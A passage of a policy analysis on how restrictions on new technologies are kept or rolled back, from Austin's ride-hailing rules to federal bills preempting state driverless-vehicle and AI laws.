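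The exit hurt riders and drivers. About 10,000 drivers lost the work, according to *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working After Austin Voted* (2016) from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against this kind of regulation. The University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017) describes a survey of more than 1,200 people in Austin about the kind of trip they had last taken with Uber or Lyft. After the exit, 42% used a smaller ride-hailing company for such trips and 41% used their own cars. Nine percent had bought a car for this purpose. The average number of these trips fell from 5.65 to 2.01 a month. The lead researcher cautioned that the results did not represent the whole city.

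About a dozen new services appeared in Austin, including RideAustin, a nonprofit that local technology investors funded with $7 million. RideAustin and another new service crashed during the South by Southwest festival in March 2017, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024). But a year after the vote, the fingerprint rule was still in force and people could still order a ride.

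The state legislature ended the rule. Days after the referendum, Governor Greg Abbott had said that lawmakers were already proposing to override it (The Texas Tribune). The companies lobbied heavily, and on May 29, 2017, Abbott signed House Bill 100, which replaced city rules with a state permit, a $5,000 annual fee and yearly background checks without fingerprints. Uber and Lyft resumed service in Austin the same day. Forty-one other states already had similar laws (The Texas Tribune).

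The bill's Senate author, Charles Schwertner, argued that passengers often cross city boundaries and that one light statewide rule would serve them better. Legislators used the same argument to bar cities from regulating driverless cars in the same session. House Bill 100 left cities one small power, according to the Austin Monitor (2017). Austin could keep its ban on picking up passengers in a traffic lane, as long as the ban applied to every driver.

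Collingridge's dilemma only partly explains what happened in Austin. The city readily understood the harm, and it had a remedy that it already applied to taxis. Ride-hailing also had low fixed costs, so by Collingridge's measure it should have been easy to control. But low fixed costs also let the companies leave at once, which made their threat to leave credible. Austin could withstand their exit, though it inconvenienced residents. It could not stop the state from overriding its rules.

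### New nuclear plants in California

California's limit on nuclear power has lasted half a century. In 1976 the legislature barred the state's Energy Commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven method for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Penn (2026) reported in September, in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, that the federal government still had no permanent place to store spent fuel and that the ban remained.

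The legislature passed the ban as an alternative to Proposition 15, a stricter ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976, and not in response to an accident in California. The ban's stated purpose was economic. Reactors stored their used fuel in pools built for the short term, and if the pools filled up, the reactors would have to shut down while customers went on paying for them. A legislative committee called the disposal problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

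That wording mattered when two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted the ban. A federal trial court agreed, an appeals court reversed the ruling, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court decided for California. *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) leaves the radiation safety of nuclear plants to the federal government and lets states decide whether they need a plant and can afford it. Federal law would therefore have preempted a ban based on fear of radiation, but it did not preempt California's ban, which was based on cost.

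The utilities called the economic reason a pretext, noting that the ban had grown out of Proposition 15, which referred to harm to the land and people of California. The justices declined to look for the legislature's real motive. They said that legislators vote for a bill for different reasons, and that California could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds. They also said that Congress could take the power away if states were misusing it. Tarlock, a law professor, approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption. A legislature could conclude from the decision that a well-chosen statement of purpose may save a law, but it could not tell how far that approach extends beyond nuclear power.

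Two justices thought the decision gave states too little power. Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, wrote that Congress had taken over only the question of how to build and run a nuclear plant safely, so a state could refuse nuclear plants because it thought them dangerous.

In 1982, while the case was pending, the Senate adopted an amendment that would have lifted California's ban by declaring that a new federal waste law satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House removed the amendment, and the House floor manager said this was done to avoid preemption. The Court took the removal as a sign that Congress had left the decision to the states.

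The utilities could not use Uber's tactic, because regulated electric companies serve fixed territories. The ban also took nothing away from people already using nuclear electricity, because it applied only to unbuilt plants. The Court said that California could not have regulated a plant's construction or operation, even for economic reasons. People who might have worked at a future reactor or bought its power had little reason to organize in 1976.

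California has found it much harder to give up a plant that people use. Its other nuclear plants have closed, but in 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature extended the life of the last one, Diablo Canyon, to 2030. The American Nuclear Society (2026), which promotes nuclear technology, calls it the state's largest source of carbon-free electricity and urged legislators in August 2026 to keep it open until 2045. Newsom said that month that he would not extend it again (Baustin, 2026). The legislature also passed a bill in August to study lifting part of the ban on new plants. According to Penn, lawmakers now worry less about spent fuel than about meeting the state's target of carbon-free electricity by 2045.

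### Short-term rentals in New York City

Airbnb and similar websites had tens of thousands of listings in New York City before the city restricted them effectively. Many were illegal, because since 2011 state law has barred people from renting out a whole apartment for less than 30 days in most apartment buildings. But the city had to find and fine hosts one at a time, and in practice this weak enforcement allowed listings to keep growing.

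New York City's Local Law 18 of 2022 requires hosts to register with the city, live in the home, and be present during a short stay, with no more than two paying guests. It also bars booking websites from processing transactions for unregistered hosts, so the city could monitor a few companies instead of pursuing thousands of hosts. Airbnb sued in June 2023 and lost in state court that August. Enforcement began in September, and most short-term listings soon disappeared or switched to stays of 30 days or more.

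The city said that short-term rentals took apartments away from residents and brought strangers into their buildings. Tenants had an interest in the law, and so did hotels and the hotel workers' union, which were well organized and had pressed the city for years to act. Many of the people who lost a cheaper place to stay lived elsewhere and could not vote in New York. Hosts lost income that some of them needed for their own rent or mortgage. Airbnb has argued that the law raised hotel prices without lowering rents. The claim about hotel prices is plausible, since the law removed some of hotels' competitors, but it is much harder to establish whether the law has made housing cheaper.

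A threat by Airbnb to leave would have had little force, because visitors could stay in hotels and leaving would have given the law's supporters what they wanted. New York State did not step in to help the company either. The Texas legislature had overridden Austin's rules, which were stricter than the state's, whereas New York City was enforcing a limit the state had already set. That may be the most important difference between the two cases, though the strength of the hotel lobby makes it hard to be sure.

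### Police use of facial recognition

Restrictions can also be difficult to keep. In December 2020, New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the city council let the police use it again to investigate violent offenses.

Virginia reversed itself even faster. A law that took effect in July 2021 barred local police from using the technology unless the legislature specifically authorized it. A second law, which took effect a year later, gave that authorization. It listed the permitted uses, set an accuracy standard and prohibited police from tracking people in public in real time. Police regained most of the use they wanted, but under more rules than Virginia had before the ban.

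The council and the legislature that had restricted the technology changed their minds without a company threatening to leave or a higher government intervening. The police department was the user in these cases. It is part of government, can speak directly to legislators and can name the cases it wants to solve. The people a ban protects are harder to find. Someone whom a ban saved from being wrongly identified by police never learns this, so they will not come to a hearing to defend the ban.

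Policy feedback therefore favored loosening. The bans were new, and no large group had come to depend on them. In New York, by contrast, hotels gained customers as soon as enforcement began, which gave them a strong reason to keep the law.

### Conditions that favor rollback

These four cases are here because they are well documented, so they cannot give a rate. They do suggest some conditions under which a rollback is more likely to succeed and last:

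- **No higher government overrides it.** This rests on three cases. Austin's rule survived the companies' departure but not the state legislature. New York City's rule had state law behind it, and Congress left California's nuclear ban alone.
- **Operators cannot leave, or the public can manage if they do.** This also rests on three cases. California's utilities could not leave, and New York had hotels. In Austin the loss of service strengthened the case for an override, even though other companies filled part of the gap.
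- **An organized group gains from the restriction.** New York supports this directly, and the quick reversals in New Orleans and Virginia are consistent with it. So is the Teamsters' success in states that have yet to allow driverless service.
- **The restriction applies only to future uses.** This rests on the California nuclear ban alone, and the failure of the human-driver bills for trucks, which also concerned future uses, counts against it.
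- **The state's stated reason is one that federal law leaves to it.** This rests on one case, but a strong one, because the Supreme Court said that a nuclear ban based on safety would have failed.
- **An accident has drawn attention to the harm.** None of the four cases turned on a single accident. The evidence comes from the suspensions of Uber and Cruise, and it supports only targeted withdrawal.

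## Federal attempts to override state rules on driverless vehicles

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules on driverless vehicles, although members had been trying since 2017. States have therefore kept the powers that Arizona and California used against individual companies and that Texas gave its motor vehicle department in 2025. The main federal limit on those powers is a 1966 statute that Congress wrote for cars with human drivers.

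### The 1966 act, an airbag and a seat belt

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires a state standard to match any federal standard on the same aspect of performance and lets the state enforce the matching standard, according to the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws*. The Act also preserves liability under common law, the judge-made law that most injured people rely on.

These provisions conflict when a jury faults a company for a design that federal rules allow. A verdict that a car should have had an airbag works much like a state standard requiring airbags. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court had to decide whether federal law allowed such a verdict. A 1984 federal standard required passive restraints, which protect people who do not buckle up, but let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices. The plaintiff argued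 that Honda should have installed an airbag.

Honda won by five votes to four, according to the Federalist Society. A summary of the majority's reasoning appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011):

1. The clause on identical standards did not bar the lawsuit, because the sentence preserving common-law liability showed that Congress did not mean that clause to cover lawsuits.
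2. That sentence did not protect the lawsuit from implied preemption.
3. The lawsuit would therefore fail if it obstructed a significant federal objective, and the Court found that it did.

Federal regulators' objective was to have several kinds of restraint on the road so that they could compare them. They worried that requiring airbags in every car would provoke a public backlash, like the one against an earlier device that kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. They also knew that airbags could injure children and that owners might not pay to replace one after it went off.

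The *Williamson* case arose from a 2002 crash that killed Thanh Williamson, who was wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let Mazda install either kind of belt in her seat. California's courts dismissed the family's lawsuit because of *Geier*, which courts elsewhere had read the same way. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal, and all eight participating justices agreed on the result. Regulators had allowed lap belts in those seats mainly because requiring lap-and-shoulder belts would not be cost-effective. The Court reasoned that many safety rules rest on such judgments, and that treating each one as a bar to lawsuits would rule out the possibility that the agency had only meant to set a minimum.

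The Court thus reached opposite results under the same statute and two versions of the same regulation. The results differed because the agency had left carmakers a choice for different reasons, which the statute does not state. In both cases the Court also gave weight to the federal government's then-current view of its own rule, and agreed with the government's lawyers. An administration may therefore be able to influence how much state law a federal standard displaces without any action by Congress.

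NHTSA has not adopted a standard for how automated systems drive, so the clause on identical standards leaves states free to set their own. That could soon change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* (Guthrie, 2026) reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new strategy for automated vehicles in September. If NHTSA adopted a standard for driving near work zones, California could no longer have a different one. The state could copy the federal standard and enforce it, but the courts would probably have to decide whether it could do so by suspending a company's permit.

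### "Design, construction, or performance": the bills of 2017

The first SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in September 2017, would have barred states and cities from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of highly automated vehicles. Unlike the 1966 act, it would have done this immediately, before any federal standard existed. Sarah Light, a professor at the Wharton School, objected to the timing in The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Vehicle Bill Leaves Safety Gaps*. NHTSA would have had two years to write a rule requiring companies to explain how they were addressing safety, and the bill did not require it to adopt any binding safety standard after that. In the meantime, NHTSA's guidance was voluntary, and states could not have filled the gap with their own rules.

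The bill's savings clause protected state laws on registration, licensing, insurance, law enforcement, crash investigations, inspections and congestion, unless a law was "an unreasonable restriction" on design, construction or performance. The exception was broad enough to cast doubt on all of these protections. Route Fifty's *The Murky Preemption Provisions in the Senate's Self-Driving Vehicle Bill* quoted Russ Brooks of Transportation for America, an advocacy group, on why the word "performance" worried city officials. In vehicle law it had usually referred to parts such as brakes and bumpers, but in a driverless car, Brooks pointed out, "the driver is now software". A state that required cars to recognize its road signs, or a city that restricted them in school zones, might therefore be regulating performance.

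The Senate's companion bill, the AV START Act, came from Republican John Thune and Democrat Gary Peters. It excluded most commercial trucks, which the trucking industry wanted it to cover. Its preemption language matched the House bill's until the Commerce Committee amended it. In *The Senate’s automated driving bill could squash state authority*, Smith called the amended version "breathtakingly broad". It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of a driverless vehicle in any of nine areas, including its capabilities, its behavior after a crash and how it took account of applicable laws. It also apparently dropped the list of protected state powers. Smith argued that, on a plain reading, a state could have fined a human for speeding but not a driverless car, and could no longer have deregistered an unsafe driverless car.

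Smith also found a problem with a sentence in the Senate bill that preserved lawsuits "subject to" the preemption clause. Smith compared this to telling someone that they may not use the television and then that, subject to this rule, they may watch *The Simpsons*, which probably means they may not watch it. "Notwithstanding" would have had the opposite effect. Smith did not know whether the senators had intended the effect of "subject to".

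Critics of the Senate bill objected to its exemptions from federal safety standards as well as its preemption of state rules. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, called the bill one of the biggest assaults ever on the 1966 act. William Wallace of Consumers Union said it could put millions of cars on the market that were exempt from federal safety standards. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the committee, wanted states to be able to hold companies to a higher standard.

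The full Senate never voted on AV START. In 2018 several Democrats, including Blumenthal, held it up over its safety provisions, its limits on states, and companies' use of arbitration clauses to keep injured customers out of court. Its sponsors failed to attach it to year-end legislation that December, and both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2019. Because preemption was only one of the objections, it is hard to say whether the bill would have passed with a narrower preemption clause. Representative Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican behind the House bill, introduced new versions in 2020 and 2021, but neither reached the House floor.

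### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Latta tried again in February 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) drops the words "design, construction, or performance" from its preemption clause and relies instead on a safety case, meaning a developer's documented argument, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe.

A company would need a safety case to sell an automated driving system or introduce one into interstate commerce. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, and how the company analyzed hazards. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets competencies such as responding to emergency vehicles, detecting pedestrians and complying with state and local traffic law. NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it. The Transportation Secretary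 would have until September 30, 2027, to turn the requirement into a formal safety standard.

In return, companies would gain protection from the states. If a manufacturer develops a safety case, no state or city could have a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the sale of its automated vehicles or their introduction into interstate commerce. States also could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them. Nothing in the preemption clause would limit state authority over:

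- traffic laws
- vehicle registration
- safety and emissions inspections
- congestion management
- insurance
- consumer protection laws that apply generally
- environmental laws.

This list is firmer than the 2017 list because it has no "unreasonable restriction" exception. But it leaves out licensing, law enforcement and crash investigations, all of which the 2017 House bill protected.

The bill advanced from a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 to 11, with its Democratic co-sponsor voting no. It went no further on its own. In June, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, a client summary from the law firm Holland & Knight, wrote that the committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the bill. The committee's leaders still hoped to add it to a larger transportation package. Unless they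 do so before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will expire.

### Trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act

Legislation on driverless trucks has had more success in Congress. On May 22, 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2. The five-year, $580 billion bill for roads, bridges and transit would also create the first federal framework for driverless commercial trucks and buses.

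According to Peters and colleagues, the Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless commercial vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. That test is more definite than the one in Latta's bill, which requires a company to conclude that its system poses no "unreasonable risk". The framework would also require a human operator aboard when a vehicle carries hazardous materials that need warning placards, or mainly carries children. Remote drivers would have to work in the United States and hold the right license, and their monitoring time would count as driving time under the federal limits on truckers' hours. These terms address some of labor's complaints, which may help explain the lopsided vote.

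Descriptions of the framework's effect on state law differ. The Office of Congressman Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026) lists a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers" in commercial vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5 among the provisions. Fong, a California Republican, had introduced the truck provisions as a separate bill, the AMERICA DRIVES Act. Holland & Knight's summary describes only a clarification that the existing preemption of state truck safety laws also covers automated trucks. Supporters quoted in Fong's announcement said that the committee had adopted "key provisions" of the earlier bill, so the announcement may partly describe what he originally proposed.

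The two versions would have different effects. Existing truck law does not automatically void a state safety rule that is stricter than the federal one. The Transportation Secretary must first review the rule, and may bar the state from enforcing it if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulations or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. In 2018 the department used this power against California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. If Holland & Knight is right, a state human-driver mandate would stand until a Secretary ruled against it, and a later Secretary might disagree. If Fong's office is right, Congress itself would settle the question.

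The package then stalled. Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said in July that the House would not take up the bill until after its August recess. Congress instead extended the existing transportation law to December 11, 2026, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), a bulletin from APTA, the public transit industry's association. The full House had still not debated the bill by the November elections, in which Democrats won control of the chamber. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left.

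The bill may carry over into the next Congress as a draft. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the transportation committee from January, wants to use it as the starting point for 2027. Davis, who works for Transportation for America, objects to the bill's approach to transportation funding and notes that as many as a third of the committee's seats could change hands. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* on November 18 that Larsen had responded coolly to calls for a different bill. If Larsen gets his way, the truck framework will begin the next Congress with the committee leader's support.

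### Four state measures under the 2026 bills

States can take all four measures below today because no federal standard covers how an automated system drives. The second column applies to Latta's bill as introduced, and the third applies to the truck framework as Holland & Knight describes it.

| State measure | SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | BUILD America 250 truck framework |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending one company's permit | Unclear; safer if the state acts through registration or inspection | Stands unless the Secretary sets the state's rule aside |
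| Human-driver mandate | Unclear; the traffic-law exception favors the state | Stands unless the Secretary sets it aside |
| Freeway ban | Probably survives if it covers every company; doubtful for one company | Stands unless the Secretary sets it aside |
| Crash reporting to the state | Preempted for serious crashes | No stated bar; federal reporting continues |

Whether a state could suspend a robotaxi permit depends on what it means to introduce a vehicle "into interstate commerce". On a narrow reading, a company does this when it first puts a vehicle on the market, so a state could still decide who may run a robotaxi service. On a broad reading, a company that builds its own robotaxis introduces them by running them. California's suspension of Cruise would then have counted as a prohibition, and a safety case would have protected Cruise from it. Smith asked the senators which reading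 was right and noted that the preemption clause does not mention a vehicle's "operation".

Another section of the bill supports the broad reading. Federal law already forbids manufacturers to introduce a vehicle into interstate commerce if it does not meet federal standards, except for testing. The bill would let the Secretary allow companies to carry passengers and freight during such tests. Companies would hardly need that permission unless carrying passengers counted as introducing a vehicle into commerce.

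A state could respond by granting permission through vehicle registration instead of a separate permit. The bill protects authority over registration and safety inspections, so a state that refused to register an unsafe model would have a better argument than one that suspended an operating permit. The Uniform Law Commission's model act of 2019 already works through registration, but California's permits and Texas's authorizations are separate from it. Smith asked whether a state could use registration to exclude an entire make or model, and thought the text seemed to suggest that it could.

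The protection applies only if the manufacturer has developed a safety case of the kind the bill describes, so a state could also argue that a document with false claims does not qualify. The bill does not settle who would judge this, and a state would have trouble making the argument without a right to see the document. The bill also mistakenly requires a safety case to cover the competencies "listed in paragraph (5)", which concerns a report to Congress. The competencies are in paragraph (4). A court would probably correct the error, but a company's lawyers could still use it.

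It is also unclear which companies the bill would protect, since it mostly concerns manufacturers. A company that runs a taxi service with driverless cars bought from someone else may not count as a manufacturer. California might then be able to suspend that company but not a rival that builds its own driving system, even if the two fleets drove equally badly.

The bill might allow the second measure, a human-driver mandate, even though the mandate would stop a company from using its vehicles without a driver. A rule that an attentive person must supervise every moving car could be a traffic law, and states would keep authority over those. Smith read the exception as seeming to allow such a rule. *Geier* makes the exception less reliable, because the bill would prevent only its own preemption clause from limiting state traffic law, and implied preemption could still arise from the rest of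 the statute. One of the bill's stated purposes is "encouraging the testing and deployment of such vehicles". A court could conclude that a mandate obstructs that purpose, much as the airbag lawsuit obstructed the purpose of the 1984 standard.

The human-driver mandates for trucks that failed in California and Colorado would have gone well beyond the federal requirement for hazardous cargo and children. A Transportation Secretary who favored driverless trucking could plausibly find that they burdened interstate commerce, since a driverless truck from Texas would have to pick up a driver at the Colorado border. The state would have to persuade the same Secretary that a driver makes the truck safer.

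A freeway ban for all driverless cars is the state restriction most likely to survive Latta's bill. It resembles an ordinary traffic law, since states have long decided which kinds of traffic may use a freeway, and it leaves the vehicles legal elsewhere. By contrast, California issued its November 2026 order against Waymo under its driverless-car permit rules, and the order applied to one manufacturer. Waymo could have argued that the order prohibited its cars "in part". If a court had agreed, California could have kept Waymo's cars off the freeways only by banning every company's driverless cars from them, which would have penalized companies whose cars had caused no problems.

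The bill is clearest about crash reporting. States could not require a manufacturer to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, if the driving system was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. California's rule that companies testing driverless cars must report collisions within ten days could not apply to those crashes. The state could still collect reports of minor collisions, such as a scraped bumper, and of disengagements and mileage.

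In place of state reports, the bill would create a national repository that state regulators could consult if they kept companies' business information confidential. Manufacturers would have to report a crash within 30 days, or within ten days of learning about it, whichever was later. California suspended Cruise 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Under the federal deadline, Cruise might not yet have had to report anything. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, so it might still have acted, but it could not have required Cruise to give its own account. A state might defend a reporting duty as a traffic law, since human drivers must also report accidents, but that argument seems weaker here because the bill specifically bans state crash reporting.

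The repository would benefit states that now collect no reports. Wyoming, for example, would gain access to data on serious crashes that it has never asked companies for. The states that regulate most actively would be worse off.

Some of Smith's other questions about the preemption language go beyond these four measures. Smith asked whether the bill would preempt a state rule requiring robotaxis to be accessible to disabled passengers, since such a rule could restrict which vehicles a company may introduce. The bill would also forbid NHTSA to require controls that only a human driver would use, and Smith worried that it could stop states from requiring a simple way for firefighters to move a stuck car. Smith's third concern was that a state might be unable to make a company update its safety case as its software and the roads change, because federal standards mostly apply to new vehicles.

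### The case for one national rule

Fong says that "a confusing patchwork of state regulations is holding us back". His office counts 35 states that allow some form of testing or deployment of driverless trucks, while others have restrictive or conflicting rules. It also expects the shortage of truck drivers to double between 2021 and 2030, to more than 160,000. Gerardo Interiano, who handles government relations for the truck developer Aurora, says the legislation will help make highways safer and supply chains stronger. The technology association TechNet sees American competitiveness as the main benefit.

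The argument against a patchwork of state rules is much stronger for trucks than for robotaxis. A truck may cross several states in a day, and one state's requirement for a human driver could disrupt the whole route. A robotaxi usually stays in one metropolitan area. Waymo has built a large business under California's permits while operating in Texas, which for years required very little. Even for trucks, the problem is mostly hypothetical, because recent bills to require human drivers in California, Colorado and Alabama all failed.

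Supporters also argue that if driverless vehicles crash less often than people do, every state that keeps them out will have deaths it could have avoided. Smith shares the concern about road deaths, which number about a hundred a day in the United States. But in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he told senators that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and that those countries did not achieve their lower death rates with driverless cars. This weakens the claim that overriding the states is the way to save lives, but it does not refute it, since a country could adopt both safer roads and safer cars.

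The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to the wide adoption of safer cars. Trial lawyers have a financial interest in the outcome, as do the companies they sue, but that does not show that lawsuits are useless. In 2019 a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance ran a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. Smith recounts that Tesla said for years it did not have key data about the crash, and acknowledged having it only after an independent expert recovered it from the car. A jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, and in February 2026 the judge found that the evidence more than supported the verdict.

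The victims could sue because they were not Tesla's customers and had not agreed to arbitration. Robotaxi passengers may well have agreed to it in an app's terms of service. The Supreme Court has interpreted the Federal Arbitration Act to prevent states from protecting people against some of these terms. Latta's bill would preserve common-law liability, but this would help a pedestrian more than a passenger who has agreed to arbitration.

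### Smith's case against preemption

Smith's main objection is that preemption could take away states' power to order unsafe vehicles off the road and leave the work to the two federal agencies responsible for cars and trucks, which Smith calls "tiny, underresourced agencies with huge mandates". The argument is strong for robotaxis, since NHTSA has no operating permit to suspend. It is weaker for trucks, because federal officials can already shut down an unsafe trucking company. Giving NHTSA a similar power over robotaxi companies would answer much of the objection, but Latta's bill as introduced does not do this.

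Smith also doubts that preemption would give companies the certainty they want. Courts took decades to work out what a few sentences in the 1966 act meant, and the new language is longer. This is partly an argument for better drafting, but Smith has read many versions of preemption language over the years and reports that the effect of every one was unclear. The four state measures above somewhat support Smith's view, since only the crash-reporting clause yields a fairly confident answer.

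On competitiveness, Smith points out that companies can choose among states. Some prefer California for its certainty and others prefer Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo has gone to both. Supporters of preemption often mention China, but under current Chinese law a company must negotiate with each city where it wants to run cars without a safety driver.

Smith's argument that local power to restrict driverless vehicles works like a boiler's release valve is harder to test. People who feel that a new technology has been forced on them may turn against all of it, while a community that can limit it may be content with the limit. California's record is consistent with this, since the state continued to permit driverless vehicles generally after it suspended Cruise. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the state had been unable to act, and public anger might have faded by itself.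 Companies can also fairly reply that if every city had this power, local restrictions could stop a service that must cross city lines. Smith's argument, though, requires only that some government close to the problem have the power.

The federal government could set national rules without taking away all of the states' power to regulate driverless vehicles. Light suggested in 2017 that states should stay free to regulate until NHTSA adopts a binding standard, as under the 1966 act. As an alternative, she proposed copying the Clean Air Act, which lets California set stricter emissions rules than the federal government and lets other states adopt California's, so carmakers face two sets of rules instead of fifty. Smith proposes that Congress direct and fund the Transportation Department to regulate automated driving, and expects that many states would then gladly defer to it.

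Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, in July 2026. It would set standard procedures for driverless vehicles that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). San Francisco's leaders supported it (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*). National procedures would help fire departments in states that have none. California already has its own rules, so it would gain from a national law only if states could still set stricter ones.

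## Federal attempts to stop or limit state AI laws

In 1966 Congress displaced state standards for car design by creating federal ones. No comparable federal statute covers AI, so little federal law could displace state AI laws. Since 2025 opponents of these laws have tried to stop or limit them through a moratorium, an executive order, and bills that would replace state duties on AI developers with federal ones. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not enacted the moratorium or the bills, and the executive order had not led any court to strike down a state AI law.

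### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One section would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws, existing or future, that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill created no federal rules to replace those laws.

Under the section's exceptions, states could have kept laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, for example by speeding up permits. They could also have enforced criminal laws, and general laws that treated AI like comparable systems, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. The exception for general laws would not have covered most AI laws, because a rule written for a problem specific to AI singles out AI.

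The definition of AI was broad enough to cover the software in a driverless car. Read literally, the section would have left in force the Texas act of 2017, which made deployment easier, and could have stopped California from enforcing the permit rules it later used against Waymo.

Republicans moved the bill through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill cannot include provisions with only an incidental effect on the federal budget. A ban on state AI laws hardly affects the budget, so the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, made it a condition of federal funding. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet networks and which TechInformed puts at $42.45 billion. The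 committee added $500 million to the program and required any state that took a share of the new money to pause its AI laws. Democrats argued that the wording also put the rest of the program at risk.

The House version of the moratorium would have given states no choice, but the Senate version would have let a state keep its AI laws by refusing the federal money. Refusing would have been easier for California than for a poor rural state.

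On June 29, two days before the deciding vote, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. The compromise shortened the pause to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics objected that companies could use this phrase to challenge the exempt laws. Blackburn withdrew her support on June 30.

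On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the moratorium's collapse to opposition from state lawmakers of both parties, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans in Congress. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear that it would fail, and Republican leaders soon tried again. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. The final bill left it out.

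### Whether Congress may simply forbid states to regulate

If Congress had enacted the House version, states could have challenged it under *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that barred most states from authorizing betting on sports. The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and businesses, but Congress may not order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. The sports leagues that were trying to stop New Jersey from legalizing betting argued that the 1992 law was ordinary preemption. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, answered that a federal provision must meet two requirements to preempt state law:

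1. It must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. The Supremacy Clause is not such a power, because it only determines which law prevails.
2. The best reading of the provision must be that it regulates private actors, not states.

The ban on authorizing betting failed the second requirement. It gave nobody a federal right to take bets and placed no federal duty on bookmakers, so it bound only the states.

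A law can meet the requirement even if Congress words it as an order to the states. The Court's example was the 1978 airline law, which it read as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits.

Supporters of a bare moratorium could use the airline example to argue that the House bill gave companies a federal right to develop and sell AI without state interference, which is a rule about private conduct. But airlines in 1978 still had to obey a large body of federal aviation law, while the House bill contained no federal rules on AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Court's decisions as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private parties, and on that reading the moratorium fails.

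The moratorium's supporters have a better precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access for three years without creating a federal tax. Congress later made the ban permanent, and it is still in force. But a tax ban leaves a company's other legal duties alone, whereas the moratorium would have suspended most state laws written for AI. A court could have ruled either way. Congress could remove most of the doubt by enacting even a light federal rule for AI companies, which is one reason later bills have included federal duties.

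The Senate's broadband condition avoided most of this problem because it rested on Congress's power to spend. Conditions on federal money must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and leave the state a real choice. In 2012 the Court held that Congress had left states no real choice when it threatened to cut their existing Medicaid funding if they did not expand the program. A state could fairly easily have refused a share of $500 million in new money. If the condition had also applied to the broadband money that states were already counting on, it would have looked more like the Medicaid threat.

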